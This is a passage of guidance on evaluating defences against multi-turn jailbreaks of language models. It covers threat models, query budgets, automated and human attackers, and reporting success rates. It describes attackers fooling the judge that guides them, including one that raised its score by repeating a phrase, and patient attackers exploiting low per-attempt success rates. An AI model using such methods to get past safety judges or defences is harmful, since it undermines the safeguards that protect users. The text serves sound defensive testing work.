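An evaluation should begin by stating the threat model, which covers what the attacker wants, knows and can observe. The attacker should know the design of the defence, including its rules and thresholds, even if the developer plans to keep them secret. A second run without that knowledge would show how much protection the secrecy adds. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists other details that multi-turn studies should report, including the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker can see hidden policy signals, whether the conversation resets between trials, and whether success means one harmful reply or a completed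 task. For a defence that links sessions, the test must also specify how many accounts the attacker controls.

The attacker's budget needs separate limits for turns per conversation and conversations per target. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, which suggests starting with about 200 conversations per target. At ten turns per conversation and 100 targets, that makes 200,000 messages. A small laboratory may have to use fewer targets, which is better than cutting turns because a test with too few turns can miss the slow attacks that the defence is supposed to stop. The results should show how the success rate rises with the budget, since a single figure can't show whether more queries would have led to more successes.

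Testers can start with an existing automated multi-turn attacker, but they should then revise it against the defence and also run it on the same model without the defence. If the attack fails there too, a low success rate with the defence shows only that the attacker is weak. The judge that guides the attack must not also produce the final score. *MT-JailBench* notes that attackers can use evaluation signals to steer later turns. An attacker that optimises one judge's score may learn to fool that judge. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, so they checked the successful attacks by hand.

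Human testers are still necessary, and one or two aren't enough. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios in the competition. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly ahead of the automated search, but the other two did worse than the search. Only the participants as a group succeeded in every scenario. A developer should recruit people with varied skills, explain the defence to them, and pay for success on new targets so that they don't keep repeating the easiest one.

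The harmless half of the test should consist of long conversations. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of about 1,010 adversarial prompts with a benign one, so it measures both harmful answers and over-refusal. A multi-turn version would pair whole conversations, matched in subject and length, and add real ones from chemists, nurses and security staff. Showing that a defence rarely interrupts harmless conversations requires thousands of them. Even if it interrupts none of 3,000, the tester can only be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%.

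Finally, results should report attack success both by attempt and by target. Suppose an attacker makes 20 attempts at each of 100 targets and succeeds 40 times, or in 2% of attempts. If all 40 successes involve the same two targets, the rate by target is also 2%, and the developer has two specific weaknesses to fix. If they involve 40 different targets, the rate by target is 40%, and a patient attacker can get much of what they want. In the human competition, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded on one challenge with MELON. At that rate, 500 independent submissions would have about an 87% chance of at least one success.
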